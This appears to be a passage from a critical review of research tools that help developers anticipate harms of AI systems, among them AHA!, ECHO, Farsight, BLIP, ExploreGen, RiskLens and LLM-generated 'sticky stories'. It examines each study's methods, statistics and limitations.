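| Assessing loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

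Neither source covered significantly more subcategories than the other for any system. Together they covered 22% to 36% more than the better source alone, and this gain was statistically significant in every case.

However, the combined list also drew on twice as many completions as either list alone. Merging two lists can never reduce the number of subcategories, and three more crowd workers per cell would probably have added some too. To show that mixing human and GPT-3 completions helps, the researchers would have had to compare three of each with six from a single source.

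There is separate evidence that the two sources had different leanings. The crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources and well-being. These differences were significant for every system except hiring. So the mixture probably did contribute something, though the table can't show how much. (The overlap between the two lists also allows a rough estimate of what both missed.)

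The near-tie between the crowd workers and GPT-3 is mostly of historical interest, because the workers took part in 2022 and GPT-3 is now many generations out of date. It would be more useful today to know whether people still think of harms that a current model misses, but that cannot be determined from these data.

### Nine experts and a long list

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people with experience in responsible AI, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each brainstormed harms for one of the five systems and then browsed what AHA! had produced for it. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would probably have missed. One had not considered the stress on human content moderators. Another was surprised to see mental health linked to loans. A third said that when a system scans employees' emails, harms from false positives are easy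 to imagine but harms from false negatives are harder. This is a good reason to give each type of error its own column.

These are people's impressions of what they would have missed. The researchers did not report how many harms each expert listed before seeing the output, or how many the tool added. They also recruited the experts through their own professional networks, so the experts may have been inclined to judge the tool kindly.

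A policy specialist raised the most serious objection. They thought that a tool like AHA! might list so many harms that most of the work would be filtering them. The tool would then have replaced the task of imagining harms with the task of reviewing them. The five systems did average more than 800 completions each, and at half a minute per completion a reviewer would need almost seven hours for one system. Sorting the completions by stakeholder and category shortens the review, but a rare and important harm is likely to be a single sentence in a large category.

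One interviewee asked for the harms to be ranked by severity, which would also help. Another wanted to know whose values the scores would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could rate severity but advise caution about automating such judgements, so the gap that Schroeder and Palmer found in the farming version remains.

The interviewees disagreed about when to use the tool. Some had watched untrained teams struggle with a blank form and wanted to give them the output as a starting point. Others feared that teams would copy the output into their assessments and never learn to think about harms themselves. Buçinca and colleagues side mainly with the second group and recommend AHA! as a check after a team has made its own list. They do not mention that a team with its own list can also skim the output for new items, which is much quicker than judging every one.

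Like FMEA, AHA! can miss harms from a system that works as designed, such as the neglect of the accessible lift, because every vignette begins with an error. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this and note that harm can also come from malicious use. Adding a column to the matrix for "the system works as planned" would cover the lift example.

### ECHO: biases as columns

A false negative is a symptom. A developer who learns that it would hurt somebody still doesn't know which decision to change. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, a paper they have since revised, therefore replaced the errors with five biases that enter at different stages of a project:

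- **Representation bias**: the training data leave out part of the population, or contain too little about it.
- **Measurement bias**: the data use a poor stand-in for what the developers want to know.
- **Algorithmic bias**: the design of the model causes uneven errors. In ECHO's vignettes, the model is too simple for its task.
- **Evaluation bias**: the developers test the system on unrepresentative cases.
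- **Deployment bias**: people use the system in a way its designers did not plan for, such as letting it decide alone when it was meant to assist.

The accessible lift example fits easily here. The scheduler uses trip counts to measure how much people need a lift, which is measurement bias. A developer who reads this knows which input to reconsider.

Tantalaki and colleagues applied ECHO to disease diagnosis and hiring. GPT-4 suggested stakeholders, and the researchers kept four for each field: the person being judged, marginalised groups among those judged, the developer, and the organisation using the system. GPT-4 also drafted a scenario for each bias in each field. Pairing each scenario with a question for each stakeholder produced 40 vignettes.

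The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science, who first attended an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm. Each judged two vignettes, choosing up to two harms from a fixed list rather than writing their own answers. The researchers took the list from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. They left out harms to society at large, which they considered too diffuse to trace to one decision, and asked about stereotyping and similar harms only for groups. They also had GPT-4 answer every vignette and pooled its answers with the students'.

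The first result is a matrix of popular choices. Each cell lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose. If no harm reached half, the cell lists the most frequent choice and any near-ties.

The second matrix comes from a statistical search for harms that respondents linked to one bias more than to the others. For each stakeholder in each field, the researchers counted how often respondents chose each harm under each bias. They then used a chi-square test to compare these counts with those expected if the bias made no difference to the choice. Where the p-value was below 0.10, they calculated an adjusted residual for each pair of bias and harm, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above or below expectation. They kept pairs with residuals above 1.64.

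The results for patients and job applicants show how much the two matrices can differ:

| Bias | Patients: most chosen | Patients: distinctive | Applicants: most chosen | Applicants: distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Worse health (60%) | – | Lost opportunity (58%) | Loss of control |
| Measurement | Worse health (63%) | – | Lost opportunity (72%) | Worse health or well-being |
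| Algorithmic | Worse health (80%) | Alienation | Lost service (47%) | Lost service, extra labour |
| Evaluation | Worse health, lost opportunity (56% each) | Lost service | Lost opportunity (72%) | Economic loss |
| Deployment | Worse health (47%) | Alienation, extra labour | Lost opportunity (44%) | Alienation, violence aided by technology |

Respondents most often chose the unsurprising answers that bad diagnosis harms health and bad hiring deprives people of jobs. They chose these harms under nearly every bias, so the harms seldom count as distinctive of any one bias. Extra labour for patients counts as distinctive of deployment bias, although only 16% chose it, because even fewer chose it under other biases.

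For marginalised groups, the main harm respondents identified was stereotyping in the diagnosis case and demeaning treatment in the hiring case. They also linked unrepresentative training data in hiring to erasure, in which a group becomes invisible to the system. Developers could be harmed too, for example by losing control over a hiring system that had begun to make decisions on its own.

### What perceived links can establish

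Five of the eight chi-square tests had p-values below 0.10. Chance alone would produce about one, so the students seem to have distinguished between the vignettes. Only the result for marginalised patient groups was strong (p = 0.001), and the other four were between 0.07 and 0.10.

The individual links between bias and harm are less reliable. Tantalaki and colleagues examined 205 pairs in those five tables and kept 23, but roughly ten would have passed even if bias and harm were unrelated. They made no correction for this, and each vignette had only about 16 answers. One of the largest residuals, which links representation bias to technology-aided violence against the developers of hiring systems, comes from two answers out of 17. They call their statistics exploratory and admit that some respondents chose violence where the vignette contained none.

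Each bias also appeared in only one scenario per field, a problem that more answers would not solve. In diagnosis, the evaluation bias scenario was about dental X-rays, the algorithmic bias scenario was about pregnancy, and the deployment bias scenario was about a chatbot that decides alone who gets therapy. Respondents who chose "alienation" for the chatbot may have been reacting to a machine in place of a therapist, and might have chosen something else for a misused X-ray system. Separating the effect of the bias from the effect of the story would require several scenarios for each bias.

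The fixed list also shaped the answers. Respondents often chose "diminished health and well-being" as the harm to a hospital. The researchers interpret this as damage to its reputation, which was not on the list, though AHA!'s crowd workers had written about reputations freely. The vignettes often describe the outcome, such as undetected cavities or the rejection of qualified applicants, so respondents were often classifying a harm they had just read about more than anticipating one.

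Tantalaki and colleagues argue that the links are plausible partly because they agree with earlier research. That agreement is less persuasive because the students had just attended a lecture on the subject. Even a link that every respondent perceived would be an opinion about cause and effect. To find out whether measurement bias does lead to a particular harm, researchers would have to trace real cases back to their causes.

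A development team can still use ECHO's matrix to decide where to look first. If respondents expect unrepresentative tests to deprive patients of a service, the team can check its test data while the data are still easy to change. But an empty cell doesn't justify skipping a check, and a harm missing from the list cannot appear in any cell. AHA!'s unfinished sentences are better for finding harms that nobody has yet named, although the responses take time to read.

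## Showing incidents and possible harms inside developers' tools

The methods described so far require a team to stop work and do a separate exercise, which many of the data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study would have skipped. Some researchers have therefore built help into the software that developers already have open, or made it quick enough to browse in ten minutes. Their tools show reports of things that have gone wrong elsewhere, a language model's guesses about what could go wrong in the developer's own project, or both.

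### A warning beside the prompt

Many people now build applications by writing a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language for a general-purpose model. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works while people write these prompts. The researchers first interviewed ten people at Google who build applications this way. The six who lacked expertise in responsible AI did not usually think about harms when writing prompts, and one engineer said he used compliance checklists only when he had to.

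Farsight sits next to the box where the developer types. Each time the developer runs the prompt, it does the following:

1. It turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. It compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database.
3. It labels a report "remotely relevant" if the similarity reaches 0.69 and "moderately relevant" if it reaches 0.75. A small coloured symbol shows how many reports fall under each label.
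4. If the developer clicks the symbol, a sidebar opens with up to 30 headlines, and with uses and harms that a language model has suggested.

Wang and colleagues chose the two thresholds by running 1,000 prompts from Google staff through the tool. About 20% of those prompts matched no report, and about 30% matched at least one that was moderately relevant. The symbol shows how closely a prompt resembles reported incidents, which is only a rough proxy for risk. It can flag a harmless prompt on a widely reported subject and may miss a dangerous one on an obscure subject.

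The full version also has a tree of possible harms. The developer confirms a short summary of the prompt and clicks on it, and the model proposes uses. Each use opens into stakeholders, and each stakeholder into harms. The model sorts the uses into intended ones, high-stakes ones (in medicine, finance or law, for instance) and misuse. For a toxicity classifier, a model that detects abusive text, three of the branches looked roughly like this:

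| Type of use | Use | Stakeholder | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Customer service agents identify abusive customers | Customers wrongly labelled abusive | Agents refuse to serve them |
| High-stakes | Police look for potential terrorists | People wrongly identified | They lose jobs or housing |
| Misuse | Hate groups look for recruits | People the groups target | Harassment and threats |

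By default the tree has two uses of each type, five stakeholders per use (two of them indirect) and one harm per stakeholder, for 30 harms in all. The developer can edit, delete or add entries, rate their severity, and have the model redo everything that follows from an edited entry. Empty boxes show hints from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, such as "increased labor?". The model was PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced.

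### What people could list on their own afterwards

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Half were software engineers, and most of the others were product managers, linguists or AI researchers. Everyone did three tasks:

1. List the harms of a tool that shortens emails, alone, in up to ten minutes.
2. List the harms of a toxicity classifier, with one of three aids, in up to 25 minutes.
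3. List the harms of a tool that summarises articles, alone again, in up to ten minutes.

The researchers assigned the aids at random, 14 people to each. After these tasks, 28 of the participants also listed harms for a maths tutor, using a different aid from before. All the tasks together produced 989 harms. Comparing the first task with the third shows whether people listed more harms alone after using an aid:

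| Aid in the second task | What it contained | Average change in harms listed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Warning symbol, sidebar and tree | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Warning symbol and sidebar | +3.00 |
| Static guide | Microsoft's Harm Modeling and Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Everyone did the email task first and the article task last, so practice or an easier final task could have raised the numbers, but either should also have raised them for the group using the static guide. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, instead of comparing the groups with one another. The gaps are so large that a direct comparison would probably have found a difference too. Part of the gap may have come from the static guide lowering the numbers, because three people listed fewer harms after using it. The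 researchers suspect that reading it had tired them out.

Seven people experienced in responsible AI, four of them authors of the paper, rated the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each participant had used. Average ratings did not change significantly after any of the aids. But the raters agreed only slightly with one another, so they could easily have missed a modest change in quality.

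People may also have written longer lists by reusing Farsight's suggestions, without having become better at thinking about harms. The suggestions are repetitive. In the output for the toxicity classifier, moderators, social media users, advertisers and customer service agents all worry about its accuracy, and the company loses customers under several uses. Someone who has just read these suggestions can reuse them for an article summariser or almost any other product. To measure how much of the gain came from such reuse, the researchers would have had to check which of the new harms had already appeared on the screen. They also tested people only once, minutes after they had used the tool, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

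The Lite group gained slightly more than the group with the tree. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support Wang and colleagues' later statement that the full version did better on every measure.

### Starting from people instead of faults

The tree may have changed what people thought about, even if it did not lengthen their lists. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers looked for patterns in the transcripts. In the first task, most people began with a failure mode, such as a wrong summary or a leak of stored data, and then looked for someone it might hurt. By the third task, more began with a person using the product for some purpose, such as a student using the summariser for homework. For the lift scheduler, this would mean starting from the people who ride each lift, one of whom uses a wheelchair, instead of from "missed faults".

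All three aids moved people in this direction, Farsight the most and the static guide the least. Both versions of Farsight also got more people to consider misuse and knock-on harms, which follow from a first harm. The full version most increased attention to knock-on harms and indirect stakeholders, which makes sense because its tree shows indirect stakeholders for every use, while the Lite version names only one direct stakeholder. The guide did slightly better than Farsight Lite at getting people to consider indirect stakeholders and high-stakes uses, but more of the Lite group had thought of indirect stakeholders from the start, which left that group less room to improve. These are counts of people in groups of 14, so the smaller differences mean little.

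Some participants' ideas went well beyond the model's output. One participant read that hate groups might use the classifier to find recruits and that moderators might use it to remove posts. She combined these and added that moderators could receive death threats from groups who felt censored. Another read that a personnel department might wrongly reject job applicants, and realised that this would undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

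### Harms listed with the tool open

Wang and colleagues separately report that people listed about four more harms on average while they had Farsight or Farsight Lite open than while they used the static guide. The difference was significant for both versions. The 28 participants who did this extra task each used one version of Farsight and the guide, half starting with Farsight and half with the guide. Again, the ratings of likelihood and severity did not differ significantly.

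This count includes harms that the model wrote. Participants kept the ones they agreed with and would report to colleagues or managers, and could add their own. Accepting a sentence takes much less effort than writing one, so the four extra harms are evidence that the lists got longer, but not that developers got better at imagining harms. AI LEGO has the same problem, because a reviewer could reword and add the concerns generated by its personas. This may not matter to a team that only needs a list, but if the aim is to train people, the harms they listed without the model's help are better evidence.

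The experiment also can't show whether the incident reports helped, because both versions of Farsight combined them with the model's guesses and no group saw either alone. Participants rated the panel of incidents lower than the other features. Some complained that the articles took time to read, or that those shown for the maths tutor were only general stories about chatbots inventing facts. When Farsight showed a report for the toxicity classifier about bias in software that judges the emotional tone of text, some participants saw at once that their classifier could have the same problem, while others passed over the report.

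Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence on published reports in *BLIP*. Their tool collects articles from *MIT Technology Review*, *TechCrunch*, *The Verge* and *WIRED*, and discards those that describe no bad effect on society. It then uses GPT-3.5 to summarise the effect in each remaining article, and files the summary under one of ten aspects of life, such as health, politics or the economy. For social media, voice assistants and virtual reality, the filtering reduced 42,405 articles to 2,616. In a check of 50 summaries, 42 were accurate. Only 38% of a sample were filed in the right category, though Pang and colleagues say most of the mistakes were cases where several categories could fit.

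Nine computer science researchers, three from each field, listed undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. All nine first relied on memory, then searched the web, and finally used BLIP. They could spend up to 15 minutes on each stage and moved on when they ran out of ideas.

| Stage | New consequences | Aspects of life covered | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 4.11 | 7.5 |
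| Web search | 3.88 | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 5.00 | 10.5 |

The fixed order worked against BLIP, because people had already used up the obvious ideas. They still listed more ideas per minute with BLIP than with the web search. Comparing BLIP with the search is fairer than comparing it with memory, since people could copy what they read in both BLIP and the search results. Pang and colleagues noticed that people searched for variations on what they had already listed. One researcher who studied mental health on social media listed mostly harms to health from memory, searched for more of them, and turned to privacy and free speech only after seeing BLIP's cards. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Pang and colleagues did not test what people could list once the tool was closed.

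In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 relevant articles in about 13 minutes. All six thought it would be useful to others in their field, but only three expected to use it again. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with social and economic effects. These responses suggest that showing people examples of harms doesn't persuade them that addressing harms is their job.

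Several of Farsight's users disliked reading about harms they could not prevent, and one warned that people have a limited "empathy quota". Wang and colleagues have since added links to safety resources, which appear when a user exports the list.

### Imagining the uses first

Farsight's users most often said that the hardest part was imagining how different people would use a product. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this step alone. GPT-4 receives the name of a technology and a list of 46 areas of life, then writes specific uses for the technology. Each description includes the area, the purpose, what the system does, who runs it and whom it affects. For example, a school might use facial recognition to match students' faces to a database and record attendance. Herdel and colleagues expected that GPT-4 would produce only the best-known uses without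 the list of areas.

GPT-4 then classifies each use by its legal risk under the EU's AI Act. Of the 138 uses it produced for facial recognition, it labelled 10 prohibited, 66 high risk and 62 limited or low risk. It marked eight as unrealistic, including one for tracking people's carbon footprints. A search of three million research papers found no discussion of 16 of the uses, such as checking the identity of asylum seekers or catching illegal loggers.

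The researchers tested the output on 12 developers and 13 compliance experts. For 94.5% of the uses, most of the experts who judged the label agreed with it. But the experts had seen GPT-4's label and its reasons before they answered, and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have accepted the label. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another. For example, when the model classified searching video footage for criminal suspects as high risk, two experts wanted to ban this use and a third thought it low risk.

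The compliance experts found ExploreGen more useful than the developers did. Developers usually receive a use that someone else has chosen, and one felt overwhelmed by having to imagine so many others. But developers may still need the model's risk labels. Without seeing them, they rated most of the uses as only slightly or moderately risky to society, although the model had classed more than half as high risk or prohibited.

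A company can use a legal category to work out which rules apply, but not who could get hurt or how. The model put checking patients' identities in the lowest category, but one of the experts pointed out that such a service could shut out people from marginalised communities. A developer who looked for harms only among the high-risk uses would have missed this harm.

### Matching incidents by their attributes

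Once a developer has a use in mind, an incident is helpful if the same thing could happen in that use. Text similarity is a poor guide to whether it could. Suppose a care home ranks its residents by how often they press a call button, and so neglects those who cannot reach it. The lift scheduler had the same flaw, since it also treated usage as a measure of need, but the two descriptions share hardly any words.

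Some newer tools use more than similarity. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes one that retrieves risks from similar model cards and from 649 recorded incidents, and prioritizes risks that have led to real incidents. It uses the model cards that Rao and colleagues collected. Developers wrote those cards, so most of the risks unfamiliar to developers have to come from the incidents.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, compare products with incidents more explicitly. Their collection has 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, which records controversies over AI and automation, and 10,443 products from a website for new software. GPT-4o describes every product and incident by the same eight attributes: type of technology, class of model, field of application, deployment setting, scale, target users, way of interacting, and type of output. The score for a pair is

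score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Here each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that attribute and 0 if they do not, and *s* is the similarity of their descriptions. The β values are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs for relevance and fitted the weights to its ratings. A match on type of technology adds 1.178 to the total and a match on field of application adds 1.058. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 adds only 0.503, about as much as a match on the way people interact with the product. But leaving *s* out nearly doubled the average squared error in predicting GPT-4o's ratings.

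RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model writes a scenario for the new product, rates likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests remedies.

Tang and colleagues compared this ranking with one that used text similarity alone, and had GPT-4o choose the more relevant incident in each pair:

| Test | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
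| 50 products not used in training | 246 | 86.2% |
| 150 products from the following 20 months | 150 | 85.3% |
| After adding 13 attributes | 245 | 91.4% |

For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing scam emails. Matching by text similarity returned an incident in which a voice assistant had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The second test is encouraging because the market had changed, with autonomous agents growing from 1% to 18% of the products.

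But GPT-4o assigned the attributes, produced the ratings that RiskLens was trained on, and judged the results, which favors a ranking fitted to its ratings. One author judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time, so RiskLens's better results are probably real, although a check by people outside the project would have been more convincing. Tang and colleagues did not compare RiskLens with Farsight as a whole, or with a language model that reranks a shortlist of incidents. The second comparison is more important now that models could process a long shortlist at once.

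The 13 extra attributes came from a study of 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess the risks of a product, explored the incidents in RiskLens, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. One said his judgements had begun as a "gut feeling" and that the sources let him justify them. The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so people may have preferred the second version because they had spent more time on it. The study also did not count harms, so its results can't be compared with Farsight's gain of two or three.

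Its more useful result is a list of what participants thought the attributes left out: whether an incident had hurt vulnerable groups, which country's law applied, what safeguards existed and how the failure had come about. Tang and colleagues added these and other attributes and refitted the weights. They also rewrote the judge's instructions to favour the same considerations, so the rise from 86.2% to 91.4% does not show that the recommendations improved.

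The new weights would not help much with the lift scheduler. If the care home incident shares the scheduler's failure mechanism (0.356) and vulnerable group (0.193), it gains 0.549. An incident about a chatbot that gives tenants bad advice gains 0.823 for coming from the same field alone, so it ranks higher if everything else is equal. The weights reflect what GPT-4o rated as relevant, and a team looking for unexpected harms might prefer to raise the weight on failure mechanism and lower the one on field.

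Some of the new attributes, such as the failure mechanism and the harms, are known for an incident, but for a product that nobody has used yet, GPT-4o must predict them from the description. If it doesn't predict that the scheduler could neglect people who depend on a quiet lift, the care home will not count as a match.

### Harms that nobody has reported

These tools can retrieve only what somebody has published, however good the matching becomes. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) mentions an entry in the AI Incident Database in which an automated personnel system dismissed employees without human oversight. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database's focus on preventing failures encourages an emphasis on technical causes. That emphasis is unhelpful for harms from systems that work as designed. Li and colleagues quote AIAAIC's definition of an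 incident, which requires a sudden event that becomes public. The accessible lift trapping the employee would qualify if a newspaper reported it, but months of postponed repairs that made him late for work would not.

Still, a publicly known harm can be new to a developer. Model cards seldom mention malicious use, so incident reports could probably teach many developers something about fraud. BLIP's results, with only three people per field, are weak evidence for this. BLIP had far fewer articles about virtual reality than about social media, yet it contributed a larger share of the lists for virtual reality, perhaps because researchers in that field already knew less about its harms.

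Reports of past harms might also draw attention away from other harms, as Shelby and colleagues feared taxonomies might. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for Farsight's suggestions but did not design their experiment to detect it. Someone could list three more harms with the tool's help and still miss one they would have thought of unaided.

A language model's guesses can go beyond recorded events, as ExploreGen's examples of catching loggers and checking asylum seekers suggest, but they can also be far-fetched. Some participants dismissed Farsight's suggestion that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, while others found it worth considering. Herdel and colleagues also warn that a model's built-in safety limits could stop it from describing the riskiest uses.

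Tang and colleagues suggest asking, for each incident, which circumstances made the failure possible and whether the new product shares them. A developer who asked this about the care home would identify the call button, and might then wonder what the lifts' trip counts don't measure.

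## Stories of surprising harms

Nahar and colleagues had watched data scientists ignore forms, training and coaching, so they wrote very short stories that they hoped reluctant readers would finish. In each story, the reader's own system hurts somebody in an unexpected way. The researchers call these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a business book about why people remember some ideas and forget others.

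### Why a story might work where a form does not

An engineer filling in a form has to work out who could be harmed, in what situation, and how the system would cause it. If they think the question does not apply, they can write "N/A". A story already contains the person and the situation, so the engineer only has to judge whether it could happen. Even to reject the story, they have to think briefly about how their system would treat that person.

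People also seem to remember stories for longer than statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which people learned about products from either a statistic summarising many reviews or a story, meaning one review with some background. People stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later, when the effect of the statistics had shrunk by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. This is only indirect evidence that teams would remember stories of harms for longer than forms, because the experiments compared product reviews with statistics. Memory matters here because a team may read a prompt during planning and choose its tests months later.

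Nahar and colleagues also drew on a theory from adult education, which holds that people revise a settled belief when they meet a case that does not fit it. The well-known cases of biased hiring and policing software would not do, because their data scientists no longer reacted to them. The researchers settled on five qualities that a better story should have:

| Quality | Reason for wanting it | In the lift story |
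|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Unexpected events attract attention and unsettle assumptions | The model neglects the person who most needs the lift |
| Concrete | Readers can picture the events, and so remember them | One employee, one lift, one bad day |
| Severe | People respond more to risks that they think serious | He spends hours trapped, and the company pays millions |
| Relevant | Readers think harder about their own work | The reader builds maintenance software |
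| Diverse | A range of victims and harms goes beyond the familiar cases | Applies to the whole set of stories |

The full lift story, a fiction written by a language model, is more dramatic than the outline given earlier. The employee complains, but the system has marked his lift as low priority and nobody acts. The lift then fails during the annual shareholder meeting, trapping him for hours while important guests tour the building. He posts about it, local television reports it, and an investigation under disability law finds dozens of buildings with the same neglected lifts.

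### The eight steps

Asking a language model for a story in a single request produced generic results that kept returning to race and gender. Nahar and colleagues therefore split the job into eight steps, most of which use GPT-4o. The practitioner first describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.

1. The software starts from a fixed set of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities or the erasure of minorities. The researchers took these from earlier taxonomies and Microsoft's fairness goals.
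2. The model lists stakeholders in four groups: direct, indirect, "direct-surprising" and "indirect-surprising". For a film recommendation system, most people think of viewers but forget the producers, whose income depends on which films the system shows.
3. The model suggests demographic details for each stakeholder, such as age or ethnicity.
4. It writes a first story for every combination of harm and stakeholder, much as AHA! did for every cell of its matrix.
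5. It writes the stories again, with the first versions as examples of what to avoid.
6. The software turns the stories into embeddings and sorts them into ten clusters of similar stories. It then samples from the five smallest clusters.
7. One model makes the stories more concrete and severe, and a second checks the result. A story that is still too vague goes back for revision, up to three times.
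8. The model picks the two stories with the gravest and most widespread harm, provided they have all five qualities.

For the lift scheduler, the second step might suggest a carer who visits a tenant on the sixth floor every morning. The carer neither uses the software nor works in the building, so an engineer could easily leave them out. This step is probably the most useful for a team writing its own stories without software, since asking who else depends on the system takes only a few minutes.

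Steps 5 and 6 both use rarity as a sign of surprise. If GPT-4o has written 40 stories about wheelchair users and two about carers, the stories about carers form a small cluster and are more likely to be selected. But a harm that a language model seldom mentions may be one that people overlook or one that makes little sense, and clustering cannot separate the two. A harm that the model mentions often may also be unfamiliar to the engineer. GPT-4o might often mention the accessible lift, for example, which could still surprise someone who has only ever looked at trip counts.

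The last step also removes most of the less dramatic harms. It would drop a story about an employee who arrives late every day because of a slow lift in favour of one about an employee trapped inside for hours. Nahar and colleagues accept this because they wanted to persuade people with a few strong stories, and they left the full list of harms to other methods. A team that uses only the two stories will therefore see a very small part of what could go wrong.

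To test the procedure, the researchers generated stories for 15 applications and compared them with ordinary stories that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. GPT-4o also did most of the judging. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones, and 99% as severe, against 68%. All the sticky stories counted as concrete, but only 2% of the ordinary ones did. The ordinary stories were therefore a weak baseline, and a reasonably skilled writer could probably have written better stories than either set.

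### An experiment with 29 practitioners

People who care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for studies of it. To reach people who care less, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general and screened out people who expressed strong interest in responsible AI. They recruited 31 practitioners from 291 responses, but lost the data from two of them when the software failed to produce their stories.

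Each participant assessed a project of their own against two of Microsoft's fairness goals, F2 on allocation and F3 on stereotyping, in random order. Everyone did the first assessment without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones about their project, each about 175 words long, and participants could ask for up to three more. Participants thought aloud throughout, and the researchers later sorted the harms participants had written down using the categories and subcategories from AHA!.

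The published averages fit a group of 13 people with ordinary stories and 16 with sticky ones:

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes, second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms, first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms, second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories, first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories, second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Subcategories, first task | 1.38 | 1.06 |
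| New subcategories, second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

In their introduction, Nahar and colleagues write that sticky stories led people to spend ten times more time, and to find five times as many new categories and 3.5 times as many new subcategories. The subcategory figure is right. The category figure should be nearer 4.5, which the researchers give later in the paper. The time figure is wrong, because 16.6 minutes is twice 8.3. The increases in each group's time don't give a ratio of ten either, since 11.2 minutes is 14 times 0.8.

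Even the correct multiple of 4.5 overstates the difference. A category counts as new if the person did not name it in the first task, so people who had named few categories had more left to find. Five of the six people who had left the first task blank happened to be in the sticky group. Across both tasks, people given ordinary stories named an average of 1.54 categories and people given sticky ones named 2.19, or about 40% more. For subcategories, the averages were 1.92 and 2.94. The difference in new categories remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for the first task, so the uneven start does not explain all of it. But a team deciding whether to use the stories should expect closer to one extra category per person than a list several times as broad.

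### Harms per minute

The sticky group worked for twice as long, so it would be surprising if they had not found more. Dividing the averages by the time spent gives these rates for the second task:

| Per ten minutes | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| New categories | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| New subcategories | 0.65 | 1.13 |

People with sticky stories listed harms no faster than the others, and perhaps slightly slower. But they reached new categories more than twice as fast, at about one every 12 minutes compared with one every 27 for the others. These rates are ratios of group averages, so the average of individual rates could differ somewhat. The stories seem to have helped by keeping people working, which made the lists longer, and by moving them away from the kinds of harm they had already named.

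Reading does not explain much of the extra time, because both groups started with two stories of the same length, and 350 words take about two minutes to read. People with ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a story as their answer. People with sticky stories were more likely to go through them one at a time and argue about whether each could happen. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories. They had listed four harms in the first task, all in one category, and then added one from another category.

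The ordinary group had no short time limit and chose to stop, so the extra minutes are partly a result of the stories and should not be dismissed as an unfair advantage. To test whether the stories also make people think better, researchers could give both groups a fixed 15 minutes.

As with Farsight and AI LEGO, the counts include harms that people may have taken from the tool. Each sticky story described a harm, often of an unusual kind, so copying one could add a new category. Some comments suggest that participants did more than copy. One participant had decided that the stereotyping goal did not apply to their system, then read a story that reminded them of their wife's country and added harms of that type.

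### Who took part, and what they did later

Every participant first did the task without stories, so practice could explain part of the rise from 1.31 to 2.31 harms in the sticky group. People may have needed a first attempt to understand the form. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, since both had the same practice and the group with ordinary stories did not improve. The experiment did not test how well a sticky story would work on someone who has not just spent five minutes looking for harms.

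Despite the screening, Nahar and colleagues classed five of the 29 as "champions", people who already promote responsible AI without being told to. They saw no substantial difference between the two kinds of story for these five, and concluded that such people are already engaged. This explanation is plausible but fits their data poorly. One champion had left the first task blank, then named harms in several new categories after reading sticky stories. Another also branched out into several categories. Five people split between two conditions are too few to establish whether the kind of story matters for champions.

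The researchers most wanted to reach people who reject the whole subject, but they found only two. One worked on code generation and spent two minutes on the first task without listing anything. This participant called a sticky story "very implausible", but then agreed that a model like theirs could be fitted too closely to English. By the end, they said they had not known such things counted as responsible AI. This is encouraging, but both participants received sticky stories, so nobody knows whether an ordinary story would have worked as well.

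Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to all 29 participants to ask whether they had done anything as a result. Nine answered, six from the sticky group and three from the other. The six described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adopting stricter standards for labelling. Of the other three, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans and had told their company's responsible AI team about the session. People with something to report are more likely to reply, and a data scientist might have improved labelling anyway. The researchers say nine replies are too few for statistical conclusions.

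### Stories about healthcare software

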